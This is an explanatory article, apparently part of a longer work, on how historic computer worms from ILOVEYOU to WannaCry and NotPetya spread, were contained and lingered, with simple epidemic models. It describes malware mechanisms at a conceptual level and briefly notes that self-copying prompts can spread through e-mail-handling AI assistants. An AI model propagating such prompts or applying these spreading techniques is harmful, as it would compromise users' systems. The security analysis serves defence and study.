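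The victims had done more than most people to protect themselves, since they were all running security software. The worm appeared one day after the company announced the flaw and released the corrected version. Shannon and Moore concluded that expecting users to install patches in time had "failed spectacularly" as a way of securing the internet. One day's notice was an extreme case. Code Red's victims had more than three weeks to install a patch that would have protected them.

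### Why fast scanning worms became rarer

Fast scanning worms became less common after the mid-2000s, most likely because speed did little to help people who wanted to make money. An infected machine is valuable to a criminal as long as it keeps working and its owner suspects nothing, but Slammer's traffic made it obvious within minutes. Scanning also reveals which machines are vulnerable. According to Staniford and colleagues, anyone who logged incoming attempts during the Code Red outbreak could easily have collected the addresses of more than 300,000 vulnerable servers, and a rival could have used such a list.

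Botnets suited criminals better than worms did. Shannon and Moore pointed out in 2004 that a botnet could exploit any flaw a worm could, while attracting much less attention, and that its controller could give the infected machines new tasks at any time. The worms they had studied each carried one fixed payload. They expected the two kinds of program to merge, with worms becoming stealthier and more flexible.

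Changes to networks probably helped too. Microsoft turned on a firewall by default in Windows XP in 2004, and home routers that share one address among several computers usually discard incoming connections that no computer inside requested. Both measures reduce the number of vulnerable hosts that a random scan can reach, and so reduce β, though it is hard to say how much of the decline they explain. They offer little protection against a worm that does not arrive by scanning. Nimda, for example, spread widely behind firewalls in September 2001, partly by sending itself as an e-mail attachment.

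## How do worms spread when there is no flaw to patch?

On 4 May 2000 a worm called ILOVEYOU spread around the world by e-mail. When someone opened the attachment, the program inside used their mail software to send copies to everyone in their address book. ILOVEYOU relied only on trust, whereas the Morris worm had exploited software flaws as well as trust between machines.

### The message and the script

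The ILOVEYOU worm's email had the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and a single sentence asking the reader to "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me." The attachment's name, LOVE-LETTER-FOR-YOU.TXT.vbs, suggested a text file, but it was a script, a short program that Windows ran when the reader opened it. Five days after the outbreak began, Bishop (2000) went through the script routine by routine in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*.

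The script first saved copies of itself under names that resembled ordinary Windows components, and set them to run whenever the computer restarted. It also changed the web browser's home page to one that would offer a password-stealing program for download. Then it used Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, to send the love letter to every address in every address book. It recorded these addresses so that later runs would email only contacts the user had added since. Because of a programming mistake, it sent nothing to an address list with only one person on it.

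The script then searched every disk the computer could reach, including drives shared with colleagues, and overwrote pictures and several kinds of program file with copies of itself. It hid music files and put copies of itself beside them. Someone who opened what looked like a photograph on a shared drive would start the worm again. CERT/CC (2000), the response centre founded after the Morris worm, warned that victims might never recover the overwritten files.

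Bishop wrote that the worm "did not apply any new techniques" and could have done far more damage. It would have mailed nobody from a computer with an empty address book. Twenty years later, the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila* attributed the mailing feature to a flaw in Windows 95. Bishop and CERT/CC examined the code and described no such flaw, so their accounts are more reliable on this point. Bishop argued that somebody could write an equally harmful script for Macintosh or Unix computers, where a user's programs could also read an address book and send mail.

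### Around the world in a day

The worm began spreading during office hours in Asia and reached Europe and then the United States as people there arrived at work. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Brock, 2000), GAO's account for a US Senate subcommittee, describes the official response. A group that shared security information among financial firms warned its members at 3 a.m. Eastern time. The government's National Infrastructure Protection Center heard at 5.45 and spent two hours trying to confirm the report. Checking was reasonable, since antivirus companies identified 20 to 30 new viruses a day and most did little harm. But the centre did not post a public alert until 11. Of 20 federal agencies that GAO asked, 12 first learned of the worm from their own users and only two from the government's alert service.

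By six that evening, CERT/CC had received reports covering more than 420,000 internet hosts, and four days later the total exceeded 500,000. These figures include only what sites chose to report. The BBC cites a reported figure of 45 million machines but gives no source, so the true number is uncertain. The cost is also uncertain, with early estimates ranging from $100 million to over $10 billion.

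Seven of the 20 agencies escaped widespread infection, largely because they used mail software other than Outlook. The Department of Health and Human Services, by contrast, received about three million of the messages, and some of its offices had trouble with e-mail for as long as six days. One official there thought that a disease outbreak in the same week would have put the country's health at risk.

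Administrators tried to block the worm by discarding any message with its subject line. Some filters also discarded warnings that mentioned ILOVEYOU by name. The worm could not rewrite its own message, but other people edited the script and released new versions, which repeatedly got past the filters. The US military counted at least 14 versions. One posed as an invoice for a Mother's Day present costing about $300, which the reader could supposedly dispute by opening the attachment. Another posed as a virus alert and could overwrite files that the computer needed to run.

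### Why nobody was convicted

Investigators traced the worm to an apartment in Manila and suspected Onel de Guzman, a student whose college had rejected his thesis proposal for a program to steal internet passwords. The Philippines had no law against computer crime. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippine Law Not Applicable in ‘Love Bug’ Case, Official Rules*, investigators turned to a 1998 law on the fraudulent use of credit cards, account numbers and passwords, but a justice official ruled that it did not apply.

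The president signed a computer-crime law in June, too late to cover an act in May. CBS News' *Love Bug Suspect Off The Hook* reported that prosecutors dropped all the charges in August because the credit-card law did not cover hacking and the evidence for theft was too weak. A bill on electronic commerce had gone before the Philippine Congress four years earlier (Cutler, 2000, *Philippines / Cyber Law*). Investigators were still pursuing de Guzman a year after the outbreak, according to The Philippine Star's *Justice slow in catching up with Love Bug suspect* (2001), but no court convicted him.

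De Guzman eventually told the BBC that he had written the worm to get other people's passwords because he could not afford internet access, and that he had not expected it to reach Europe or America. He had reason to play down his intentions, but the password-stealing component fits his story. If he was telling the truth, he greatly underestimated how far the worm would spread when he added a feature that mailed it to strangers' contacts.

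### Mail from people you know

People often judge whether a message is safe by looking at who sent it. ILOVEYOU exploited this habit by sending itself from people's accounts without their knowledge. CERT/CC warned that recipients would "most likely recognize the sender" and advised people not to run code from anyone unless they knew where the code came from.

An infected e-mail can spread even if very few recipients open it. Melissa, an e-mail virus of March 1999, travelled inside a Word document and generally sent itself to the first 50 addresses in a victim's address book. If all 50 recipients are new to the outbreak, the reproduction number is 50 times the share who open the document, so the outbreak grows if more than one in 50 does. ILOVEYOU had no such limit on addresses, so if each victim had 200 contacts, it would grow if more than one in 200 opened it. Training helped. Brock reported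 that many infected messages reached the Departments of Commerce and Justice but few people opened them. But to stop the spread this way, an organisation would need almost everyone to be careful almost every time.

Melissa reached more than 100,000 computers at over 300 organisations between a Friday and the following Monday, according to GAO's *Information Security* (1999). It overloaded mail servers but did no reported lasting damage. GAO predicted that the next such virus would probably spread faster and do more harm, and ILOVEYOU did both 13 months later. Brock said ILOVEYOU spread faster because it was released on a working day and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book.

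The calculation above does not account for the many contacts that friends and colleagues share. A worm may send 50 messages mostly to people who have already received it. How far it spreads depends on the network of address books. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002) reconstructed this network for a large university in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*. They began with 27,841 users and kept the 16,881 who had read their mail in the previous 90 days. If Alice's address book contained Bob's address, they drew a link from Alice to Bob, since a worm on her computer could reach him. They left out all links to people outside the university.

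Only about a quarter of the users had an address book, with an average of 12 entries. That gave an average of 3.4 links per user across the whole group, easily enough for a worm to keep spreading. Only 23 per cent of the links had a matching link in the other direction, but the figure would have been about 0.1 per cent if people had chosen their contacts at random. People with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's, so the users best placed to spread a worm were also among the most likely to receive it.

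Newman and colleagues then worked out how far a worm could travel if every recipient opened it. An outbreak that reached the well-connected core would infect at least 9,108 people, or 54 per cent of the network. Everyone else was safe because no chain of address books led from the core to them.

The researchers next removed users from the network to represent protected computers. Removing users at random, which the researchers considered roughly equivalent to the antivirus precautions of the time, reduced the largest possible outbreak only slowly. Removing those with the largest address books first was much more effective, and once about 10 per cent of users were gone, hardly any outbreak was possible.

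That 10 per cent is probably too optimistic for e-mail as a whole. *Email Worm Modeling and Defense* objected that the study ignored mailing lists, where one address can reach hundreds of people, and that most e-mail worms collect every address stored on a computer, not just those in the address book. Both would give a worm more routes around the protected users. The general advice has better support. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt, 2002), which used records of sent messages, also recommended monitoring the most connected addresses more closely.

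### Microsoft changes the defaults

The ILOVEYOU worm spread through Outlook features that people had uses for. Outlook let users open attachments and let other programs read the address book and send mail. Handheld organisers, for example, needed the address book to keep their own copy up to date. A patch can make a program reject malformed requests that no honest user would send, but ILOVEYOU made no such requests. To stop it, Microsoft had to restrict things its customers did legitimately.

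Bishop suggested denying scripts access to the address book, but was unsure how much this would reduce Outlook's usefulness. A month later Microsoft released an update that did something similar. Outlook would now block attachments that could run as programs, and would ask the user before letting another program read the address book or send mail, with "No" as the default answer (Microsoft, 2000). Steven Sinofsky, the executive in charge of Office, said it was unprecedented for the company to reduce functionality in this way. AI assistants that answer e-mail need much the same permissions that the update restricted, which is partly why self-copying prompts can spread through them.

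The update protected only the people who installed it. Microsoft's *Taking Steps to Secure Outlook* explains that the blocking was built into Outlook 2002 and later versions, but people with older versions had to download it. The guide also advised companies to keep teaching their staff not to open attachments from unknown senders. That would not have helped against ILOVEYOU, which came from people the recipients knew.

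### Shai-Hulud and the trust between programmers

In September 2025 a worm spread among software developers by a similar route. Developers usually install packages of ready-made code published by others rather than write a whole program themselves, and many of these packages depend on further packages. The largest collection of JavaScript packages is the npm registry, run by the code-hosting company GitHub. A package's maintainer can publish a new version with a token, a string of characters that works like a password. Other people's computers may then install the new version with little or no human review.

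The worm, known as Shai-Hulud, ran when a developer installed an infected package, and it searched their computer for these tokens and other credentials. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in its alert *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) that the worm sent what it found to the attacker and also posted it in a public repository, an online folder for code. It then logged in to npm as the developer, added itself to their other packages and published them. In the registry, these releases looked like updates from the maintainer. NotPetya had also used stolen credentials to move between computers in 2017.

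CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages. CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025), issued the same day, reported over 180. A news extract in Briefly's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* may explain the difference, since it reports 195 packages and more than 500 malicious versions. These numbers are small compared with those for the worms of the early 2000s, but each package could infect anyone who installed it.

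*Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) describes how GitHub removed the infected packages and blocked new uploads that contained the worm's known markers. It claims that without prompt action by GitHub and package maintainers, the worm could have caused "an endless stream of attacks." GitHub was assessing its own response, but the claim is plausible because every new infected package had to pass through a registry GitHub controlled, a degree of control that nobody had over e-mail in 2000.

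Deleting packages did not disable the stolen credentials, so CISA told organisations to replace all their developers' credentials immediately. It also told them to use only known-safe package versions released before 16 September, and called for a login method that resists phishing.

A new version of the worm appeared in November. *Shai Hulud Software Supply Chain Attack* (Berrueta, 2026) cites Microsoft's sightings of its files between 24 November and 1 December, and notes that the attack came before npm's deadline for revoking old tokens. The Western Australian government advisory *NPM Supply Chain Compromise Activity* (WASOC, 2025) describes this version as destructive and again spreading through maintainers' accounts. BeyondMachines listed affected packages from companies including Zapier, PostHog and Postman, along with hundreds of supporting libraries. Blocking the September worm's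 markers had the same weakness as filtering for "ILOVEYOU", since an attacker could change them.

GitHub's longer-term remedy was to make publishing less convenient. heise online's *After major npm attack* reported that developers would need a second proof of identity to publish from their own computers, and that tokens would expire after a limited time. In *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025), GitHub also announced a review period in which a package's owner would have to approve a new version before anyone could install it. A worm with a stolen token could still submit an infected package, but the owner would have a chance to notice it during the review.

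In 2026 GitHub was still describing a pattern of attacks that stole credentials and spread to hundreds of projects. More aggressive automatic blocking would also stop some honest releases. Developers publish over 30,000 packages on npm each day, and hundreds of them contain malicious code. GitHub has a person check each suspected package before removing it, because wrongly flagging even 1 per cent would disrupt hundreds of honest releases a day.

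## Why do worm infections last for years?

In September 2014 nearly a million computers still had Conficker, a Windows worm that had appeared almost six years earlier. Its controllers had long since abandoned it, and a patch for the flaw it exploited had existed since before the worm's release. Defenders had contained Conficker, meaning that they had largely stopped its controllers from using it, but eradicating it would have required someone to clean or replace every infected machine.

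### A worm that arrived after its patch

Microsoft issued the patch on 23 October 2008, without waiting for its usual monthly release, because attackers already had working exploits and a worm could spread through the flaw without any action by the victim. Conficker followed on 21 November, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history paid for by the US Department of Homeland Security. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

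A second version, released in late December, could spread without the flaw by copying itself onto USB sticks and into shared folders with weak passwords, so even a patched computer could catch it. Conficker also switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, and it blocked access to security websites, so an owner who suspected a problem would have had trouble downloading a fix.

### How the controllers lost their botnet

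Conficker was meant to create a botnet, so each infected machine had to find its controllers to get instructions. Earlier botnets had typically contacted a few dozen fixed domain names (names such as example.com that lead to a particular computer), and defenders had learned to block them. Conficker calculated 250 new names every day. Its controllers could send orders by registering any one of them, so defenders had to block all 250, or more than 90,000 a year.

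The names looked random but depended on the date, so researchers who worked out the formula could produce each day's list in advance. In January 2009 security companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names began working together to register or block the names first. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 2* (2009) describes how this group, which became known as the Conficker Working Group, brought in the operators of all eight domain endings that the worm used, such as .com and .org. These operators could block names far more cheaply than anyone could buy them one at a time.

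The group directed many of the names to a sinkhole, a set of servers that recorded each infected machine's request and sent back no orders. CAIDA, a research centre that monitors internet traffic, pointed out that anyone who registered the names could use such records to study the worm's spread.

The controllers responded in early 2009, when small errors by the group let them reach part of the botnet and move nearly a million machines to a new version. From 1 April, this version calculated 50,000 domain names a day under more than a hundred domain endings. The group had less than three weeks to arrange cooperation across over 100 countries, yet it blocked most of the names. But the new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, so the controllers could update it without domain names.

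Registering a domain name that a worm contacts redirects an infected machine's requests but doesn't remove the worm, which keeps searching for new hosts. Conficker therefore went on spreading for nearly two years after the Conficker Working Group formed. Members told The Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the botnet from its author and their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected computers. Some doubted that a complete cleanup had ever been realistic.

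### Six years of cleanup

A botnet's size usually depends on both attackers and defenders, which makes cleanup hard to measure. Conficker was easier to study because its controllers had abandoned it. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) analysed logs from the Conficker sinkhole for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

The researchers first had to turn internet addresses into a fair measure of infected machines. A German home connection typically received a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. Counting all the addresses seen in a week would therefore have greatly overstated Germany's infections. The researchers instead used the average number of addresses seen per hour, which misses machines that are switched off but makes countries easier to compare. They divided this by the number of broadband subscribers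 and discarded the most extreme outlier weeks, most of which reflected faults in the sinkhole.

For each country, the study fitted a logistic curve up to a peak, followed by a decline at a constant percentage rate. Most peaks came around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. After that, infections in the median country fell by about 0.9 per cent a week, or 37 per cent a year. The annual decline ranged from about 23 per cent in the slowest countries to more than 50 per cent in the fastest.

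Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national cleanup campaigns that gave internet providers data on infected machines so that they could warn customers and help them remove the infection. Asghari and colleagues found no clear sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries. Their statistical test gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. With only a handful of campaigns to compare, the test could have missed a modest benefit. The organisers of the German campaign also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before their centre opened in 2010. Still, the result suggests that the campaigns did not have a large effect.

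The campaigns were well targeted, since most infected machines belonged to customers of ordinary internet providers. The researchers suspected that some providers ignored Conficker because its controllers could no longer use it. Two North American providers that warned their customers reported that some customers repeatedly ignored the notices and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm.

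Software piracy was a much better predictor of how badly a country suffered. Other things being equal, infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high piracy as in those with low piracy. The Rendon Group believed that counterfeit copies of Windows could not get the patch. Microsoft said it supplied security updates to them too, but many people with counterfeit copies had turned off automatic updates, fearing that one would disable their software. In many countries, Conficker also declined more slowly than the use of the old Windows versions it could infect, so its remaining victims were apparently less likely than other people to replace their computers.

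A later count by DomainTools, a company that tracks domain names, found over 700,000 infected addresses still checking for instructions nearly seven years after the worm appeared. If that number kept falling by 37 per cent a year, about 4,000 would remain in late 2026. The true figure could easily be higher, because the last infections may be on machines that nobody maintains.

### When reinfection nearly balances cleaning

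An infection's half-life is the time it takes for the count of infected machines to halve. Conficker's count fell by 0.9 per cent a week, which gives a half-life of 0.69/0.009, or about 77 weeks. Reducing a million infections to one would take about 20 halvings, or nearly 30 years at this rate.

The number of infected machines can fall by only 0.9 per cent a week even when people clean more than that, because the remaining copies keep causing new infections. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted that organisations had cleaned machines, restarted them and found that the worm had returned. If people clean 5 per cent of infected machines a week and the remaining copies cause new infections equal to 4.1 per cent, the total falls by only 0.9 per cent.

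In this example the reproduction number R is 4.1/5, or 0.82. If people clean a fraction γ of the infected machines each week, the half-life is:

0.69 / (γ(1 − R))

The half-life becomes extremely long as R approaches one, because the denominator approaches zero. The table starts with a million infected machines and uses a constant cleaning rate of 5 per cent a week.

| New infections per 100 machines cleaned | Net decline per week | Half-life | Infected machines after five years |
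|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14 weeks | 2 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 28 weeks | 1,500 |
| 82 | 0.9% | 77 weeks | 96,000 |
| 95 | 0.25% | 5.3 years | 520,000 |
| 100 | 0% | No decline | 1,000,000 |

Near the balance point, a little more cleaning helps a lot. In the 77-week row, cleaning 6 per cent of machines a week instead of 5 would cut the half-life to about 36 weeks. If people cleaned only 4 per cent, the number of infected machines would start growing again. Without reinfection, cleaning just 0.9 per cent a week would give the same 77-week half-life, and the same one-fifth increase in cleaning would shorten it only to 64 weeks.

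It is unclear which case is closer to the truth. Asghari and colleagues modelled infection and recovery separately, but for some countries different combinations of the two fitted the data equally well.

### Mirai and the default password

Conficker's victims could install a patch or run a removal tool, but an internet-connected camera may have no screen to show a warning, and its owner may not know it is a computer. In 2016 the Mirai worm built a botnet from cameras, home routers and similar devices. Manufacturers had shipped many of them with a standard username and password, which the owners never changed. Mirai scanned for devices that accepted remote log-ins and tried a short built-in list of these defaults.

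Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* describes how Mirai's controllers attacked Sony's PlayStation Network and overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose servers helped browsers find websites. Many people in the United States and parts of Europe lost access to Amazon, PayPal, Twitter and other sites. Michael Bailey, who co-wrote a 2017 study of Mirai, told Engadget that researchers had not thought the devices Mirai infected were useful to attackers.

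Restarting a device removed Mirai, as it had Code Red, but the password stayed the same, so another copy could soon get in. Mirai's author also published its source code, so other people could add passwords, exploits and support for more kinds of device. New versions still appear. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reported one in August 2026. Moobot, an older variant, survived a court-authorised operation against it in 2024. *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity* (Lake, 2026) describes an exposed server that held Moobot's source code and records of active attacks.

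Britain has since banned easily guessable default passwords on such devices, which should help with new products but does not change the passwords on old ones. Engadget also credits internet providers with responding to Mirai "to great effect" by notifying infected customers and limiting their access to a short list of safe websites. This seems to conflict with the Conficker study. A likely explanation is that customers act when they lose most of the internet but can easily ignore a letter about a dormant worm.

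### Kimwolf and the cheap TV box

In 2025 a botnet called Kimwolf took over more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android boxes for streaming television. It spread through residential proxies, which are programs that let outsiders send their internet traffic through someone's home connection. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that mobile apps and games often include this software without making it obvious, and that many models of unofficial TV box come with it installed and have no discernible security. Kimwolf's operators used the proxies to reach other devices on the same home network. Home routers block unrequested connections from outside, but this gave little protection because the proxy was already inside the network.

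XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* gives the most direct measurement of the Kimwolf botnet's size. XLab, a Chinese security company, took control of one of the botnet's domain names and saw 1.83 million addresses contact it on 4 December 2025. The three-day total was 2.7 million, but this counts some devices more than once. Both figures also miss some devices, because XLab controlled only some of Kimwolf's domain names and many devices would have been switched off. XLab concluded that more than 1.8 million devices were infected. The security company Synthient estimated over two million, according to Techzine's *Kimwolf botnet affects 2 million Android devices*. An AFP report in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), also puts the peak above two million. It covers Anthropic's use of Kimwolf to estimate how far an AI worm might spread.

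Defenders found Kimwolf much harder to contain than Conficker. Clubic's *Comment ces chercheurs tentent d'enrayer les botnets Kimwolf et Aisuru* reported that the network company Lumen blocked more than 550 control servers belonging to Kimwolf and a related botnet in four months, but the operators were back within hours each time. After other defenders disabled several of Kimwolf's domain names, the operators began storing the control server's address on the Ethereum blockchain, a public record kept by many computers at once, and left a taunting message claiming to have hundreds of servers. No registry can remove an entry from Ethereum the way registries blocked domain names for the Conficker Working Group.

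The developers of the Kimwolf botnet modified it in response to the December takedowns, and Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the new version on 3 February 2026. On 19 March American authorities seized domains and servers used by Kimwolf and three other botnets, while police in Canada and Germany pursued the people who ran them. The four botnets together comprised more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. An arrest followed in May, but *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) still described Kimwolf as a threat in August.

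Techzine advised owners to wipe or destroy an infected streaming box, but many have little reason to do so while it still plays television. Benjamin Hatton of a small internet provider wrote on the NANOG mailing list for network operators about telling customers that their box was using up their whole connection. Some took no action, saying they had bought it from Walmart or Amazon, or accusing the company of trying to sell them cable.

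### Old infections and new harm

Most of Conficker's surviving copies did little damage. The worm's best-known use was a fraud that began on 9 April 2009, when infected machines received a program that sold fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Nearly a million people bought it, and in 2011 police in several countries arrested people connected with the $72 million scheme. More machines were infected at the peak, around the end of 2010, than during the fraud, but by then the botnet's controllers could no longer reach most of them.

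Kimwolf's infections were more dangerous because its operators remained active. They sold access to the devices and used them to flood targets with traffic. XLab confirmed that Kimwolf took part in one attack of nearly 30 terabits a second, among the largest on record. The number of infected machines is therefore a poor measure of harm unless we also know who can control them.

An abandoned infection can be a sign that a computer has other infections. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's IP addresses with those of GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious botnet, and found that 15 per cent of the GameoverZeus addresses also appeared in Conficker's logs. Computers change addresses over time, which may have inflated that figure, but the overlap was still 6 per cent when they compared the lists day by day. Both botnets had reached only a small share of broadband subscribers, so even 6 per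 cent is far more than chance would produce. A computer on which Conficker had switched off updates could remain open to other attackers long after Conficker's controllers had lost interest.

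## How did WannaCry and NotPetya cause worldwide damage in 2017?

In May and June 2017 two worms broke into Windows computers with the same stolen exploit, although Microsoft had already issued a patch. On 12 May WannaCry locked staff at English hospitals out of their records. NotPetya, which began spreading on 27 June, could also infect patched computers, and it halted container ports around the world.

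### The exploit and the patch

Windows computers share files and printers through a system called Server Message Block. Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017) describes a flaw in the first version of this system that let an outsider run programs on a computer by sending it a specially crafted message. EternalBlue, the code that exploits this flaw, probably came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said WannaCry used exploits stolen from the agency, according to DV Hardware's *Microsoft confirms WannaCrypt worm uses exploit stolen from NSA*. Minárik's *NotPetya (2017)* says only that the NSA possibly developed EternalBlue.

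The NSA kept the EternalBlue exploit to itself for five years, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Secrecy preserved a way into foreign computers, but left everyone else's computers open to anyone who found the same flaw or stole the exploit. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. Microsoft had reportedly received a warning and had issued a patch a month earlier. Once EternalBlue was public, a worm's author could use it instead of finding a flaw and writing an exploit.

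| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues the patch |
| 17 March | NHS Digital, the technology body of England's National Health Service (NHS), asks hospitals to install it |
| April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its request |
| 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide, and a researcher stops it that evening |
| 19 May | The NHS ends its emergency response |
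| 27 June | NotPetya spreads from Ukraine |

### WannaCry and the address that stopped it

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key. Ransomware did not usually spread fast, because it depended on people opening attachments. WannaCry combined ransomware with a component that used EternalBlue to spread it. Each infected computer attacked others on its local network and also tried random internet addresses, as Code Red and Slammer had, according to an analysis by Microsoft (2017). Microsoft could not establish how the first computer was infected.

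WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits the British government. The BBC's *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the number of countries above 150. Steinberg and colleagues give a peak rate of 10,000 computers an hour, fast enough to more than double the total in another day.

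Each new copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a web address made up of random-looking letters. If nothing answered, the copy encrypted files and looked for more victims. If the address answered, the copy shut down, so the address worked as an off switch, or "kill switch". Nobody owned the address until the evening of 12 May, when a security researcher registered it. After that, new copies that could reach the address shut down.

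WannaCry's developers probably included the check to make the worm harder to study. Researchers often run suspicious programs on isolated test systems that answer every web request, so an answer from an unregistered address would have suggested that the worm was running on a test system. If so, the precaution backfired, much as the Morris worm's one-in-seven rule may have done.

The kill switch did not protect everyone, because any copy of WannaCry that got no answer from the kill-switch address would still encrypt files. Administrators normally block addresses that malicious software contacts, but Microsoft told them to leave this one open. The worm could not connect through a proxy server, so companies that sent all their web traffic through one had to set up an answering address on their own networks. Files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted, and a different worm could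 still exploit the same flaw on unpatched computers.

WannaCry demanded $300 in Bitcoin and unlocked a few files free to show that recovery was possible. It was supposed to give each victim a separate payment address, but a programming error made it show nearly every victim one of the same three. The criminals could not reliably tell who had paid, so victims who paid had little reason to expect a key to unlock their files. Officials told the National Audit Office that no NHS organisation paid. The hospitals lost the use of their computers whether or not the criminals could collect any money.

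### The effect on English hospitals

WannaCry locked staff out of their devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals, ambulances and mental health services, though it did not target them specifically. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but were not counted as infected. Some of these had shut down their e-mail and other systems as a precaution, and others shared data with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 general practices, where most patients see a doctor. Early coverage such as HuffPost's *NHS Cyber 'Wannacry' Attack Could Have Been Avoided With 'Basic' Security* gave the number of affected trusts as 81, which the auditors later corrected to 80.

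The first report reached NHS England's emergency team at 1.06 p.m., and NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. Officials did not settle who would lead the response until 6.45 p.m. The health department had a plan for a cyberattack but had never rehearsed it locally. As in 1988, the outbreak disrupted the communication people needed to fight it, because many trusts had lost their e-mail or switched it off. Staff used WhatsApp on their own phones instead.

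By 19 May the NHS had found 1,220 infected pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 per cent of the total. That count excludes scanners and laboratory machines that staff had unplugged from the network to protect them. Doctors in other parts of a hospital could not receive scan results, and some trusts went back to pen and paper for patients' medication. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

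Estimates of the number of cancelled appointments differ mainly because they cover different things. NHS England counted 6,912 between 12 and 18 May, excluding follow-up appointments. It then estimated the follow-ups from their usual ratio to first appointments, which brought the total to 19,494, including operations. It did not plan to establish the actual number.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used hospital records to compare how far infected and uninfected trusts departed from their normal activity that week. It found about 60 extra outpatient cancellations a day at each infected trust, or 13,500 in all (95% confidence interval 9,500 to 17,600). This is the better estimate of the effect of infection itself, because it accounts for the many appointments that hospitals cancel anyway. English trusts had cancelled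 about 164,000 outpatient appointments in the previous week. But the 13,500 figure leaves out cancelled operations and any extra cancellations at trusts that were disrupted without being infected, so the two estimates are compatible.

Infected hospitals also admitted about 6 per cent fewer patients than expected, and 3,800 fewer people came to their emergency departments. Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. The health department's estimate was about £92 million, but that included £73 million for restoring data and systems.

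The researchers found no rise in deaths in emergency departments. This is weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because only 310 people died in them across England that week, so a small increase at the infected hospitals would have been hard to detect. The NHS also cancelled at least 139 urgent appointments for suspected cancer. Any harm from those delays would have appeared later and in different records.

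The kill switch probably spared many more hospitals. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east, and NHS England believes this was because the worm reached them before the researcher registered the address. By mid-September officials had found 92 more organisations whose computers had tried to contact the address. Some of those attempts may have come from security staff, but others probably came from infected computers on which WannaCry had shut itself down.

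Ghafur and colleagues calculated that if every trust had been infected, the lost activity would have been worth £35 million. They reached this figure by scaling up the losses at the infected trusts, whose patients could often go to another hospital. If all the hospitals in a region had failed together, patients would have had nowhere nearby to go, so the harm could have grown much faster than the number of infections.

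### NotPetya and the computers that had the patch

Steinberg and colleagues report that about a million Ukrainian businesses, or 80 per cent of the total, used a tax-filing program called M.E.Doc. Attackers stole a password from an employee of the company that made M.E.Doc, got into a server that nobody had updated for four years, and hid their own code in the program's updates. Customers' computers installed these updates as usual.

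Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports that the company observed M.E.Doc's genuine updater starting NotPetya on some computers at about 10.30 GMT on 27 June. The March patch could not have prevented this, because the worm arrived through a supplier that the victims had reason to trust, as Shai-Hulud would in 2025.

Once inside a network, NotPetya could spread with EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, both of which the March patch blocked. Where these failed, it used stolen log-in details, as Microsoft's *Update on Petya malware attacks* (2017) describes. It stole them using a technique from Mimikatz, a tool that the French programmer Benjamin Delpy had written to demonstrate a weakness in Windows. To spare people from logging in repeatedly, Windows kept their passwords in memory in encrypted form, but it kept the decryption key there too. Microsoft had at first dismissed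 the problem, arguing that an intruder who could read that memory must already have broken in.

NotPetya could also spread to patched computers by using stolen passwords. A technician repairing a receptionist's computer might log in with an administrator account that worked throughout the company. If NotPetya later infected that computer, it could find the technician's password and use it to log in to other machines. The patch could not protect those machines because the worm was logging in with a correct password.

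A few unpatched computers can endanger the rest. Suppose one computer in a company installs the infected M.E.Doc update, and the company has 1,000 others on the same network. On one computer in ten, chosen at random, the worm can find a password that works on all the others. It can use the exploits to reach every unpatched computer and search each one for such a password. If k computers are unpatched, the worm searches k + 1, counting the first, and the chance that it finds a password on at least one is 1 − 0.9^(k+1).

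| Share of the 1,000 computers with the patch | Computers the exploits can reach | Chance that the worm can reach all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10% |
| 99% | 10 | 69% |
| 98% | 20 | 89% |
| 95% | 50 | more than 99% |

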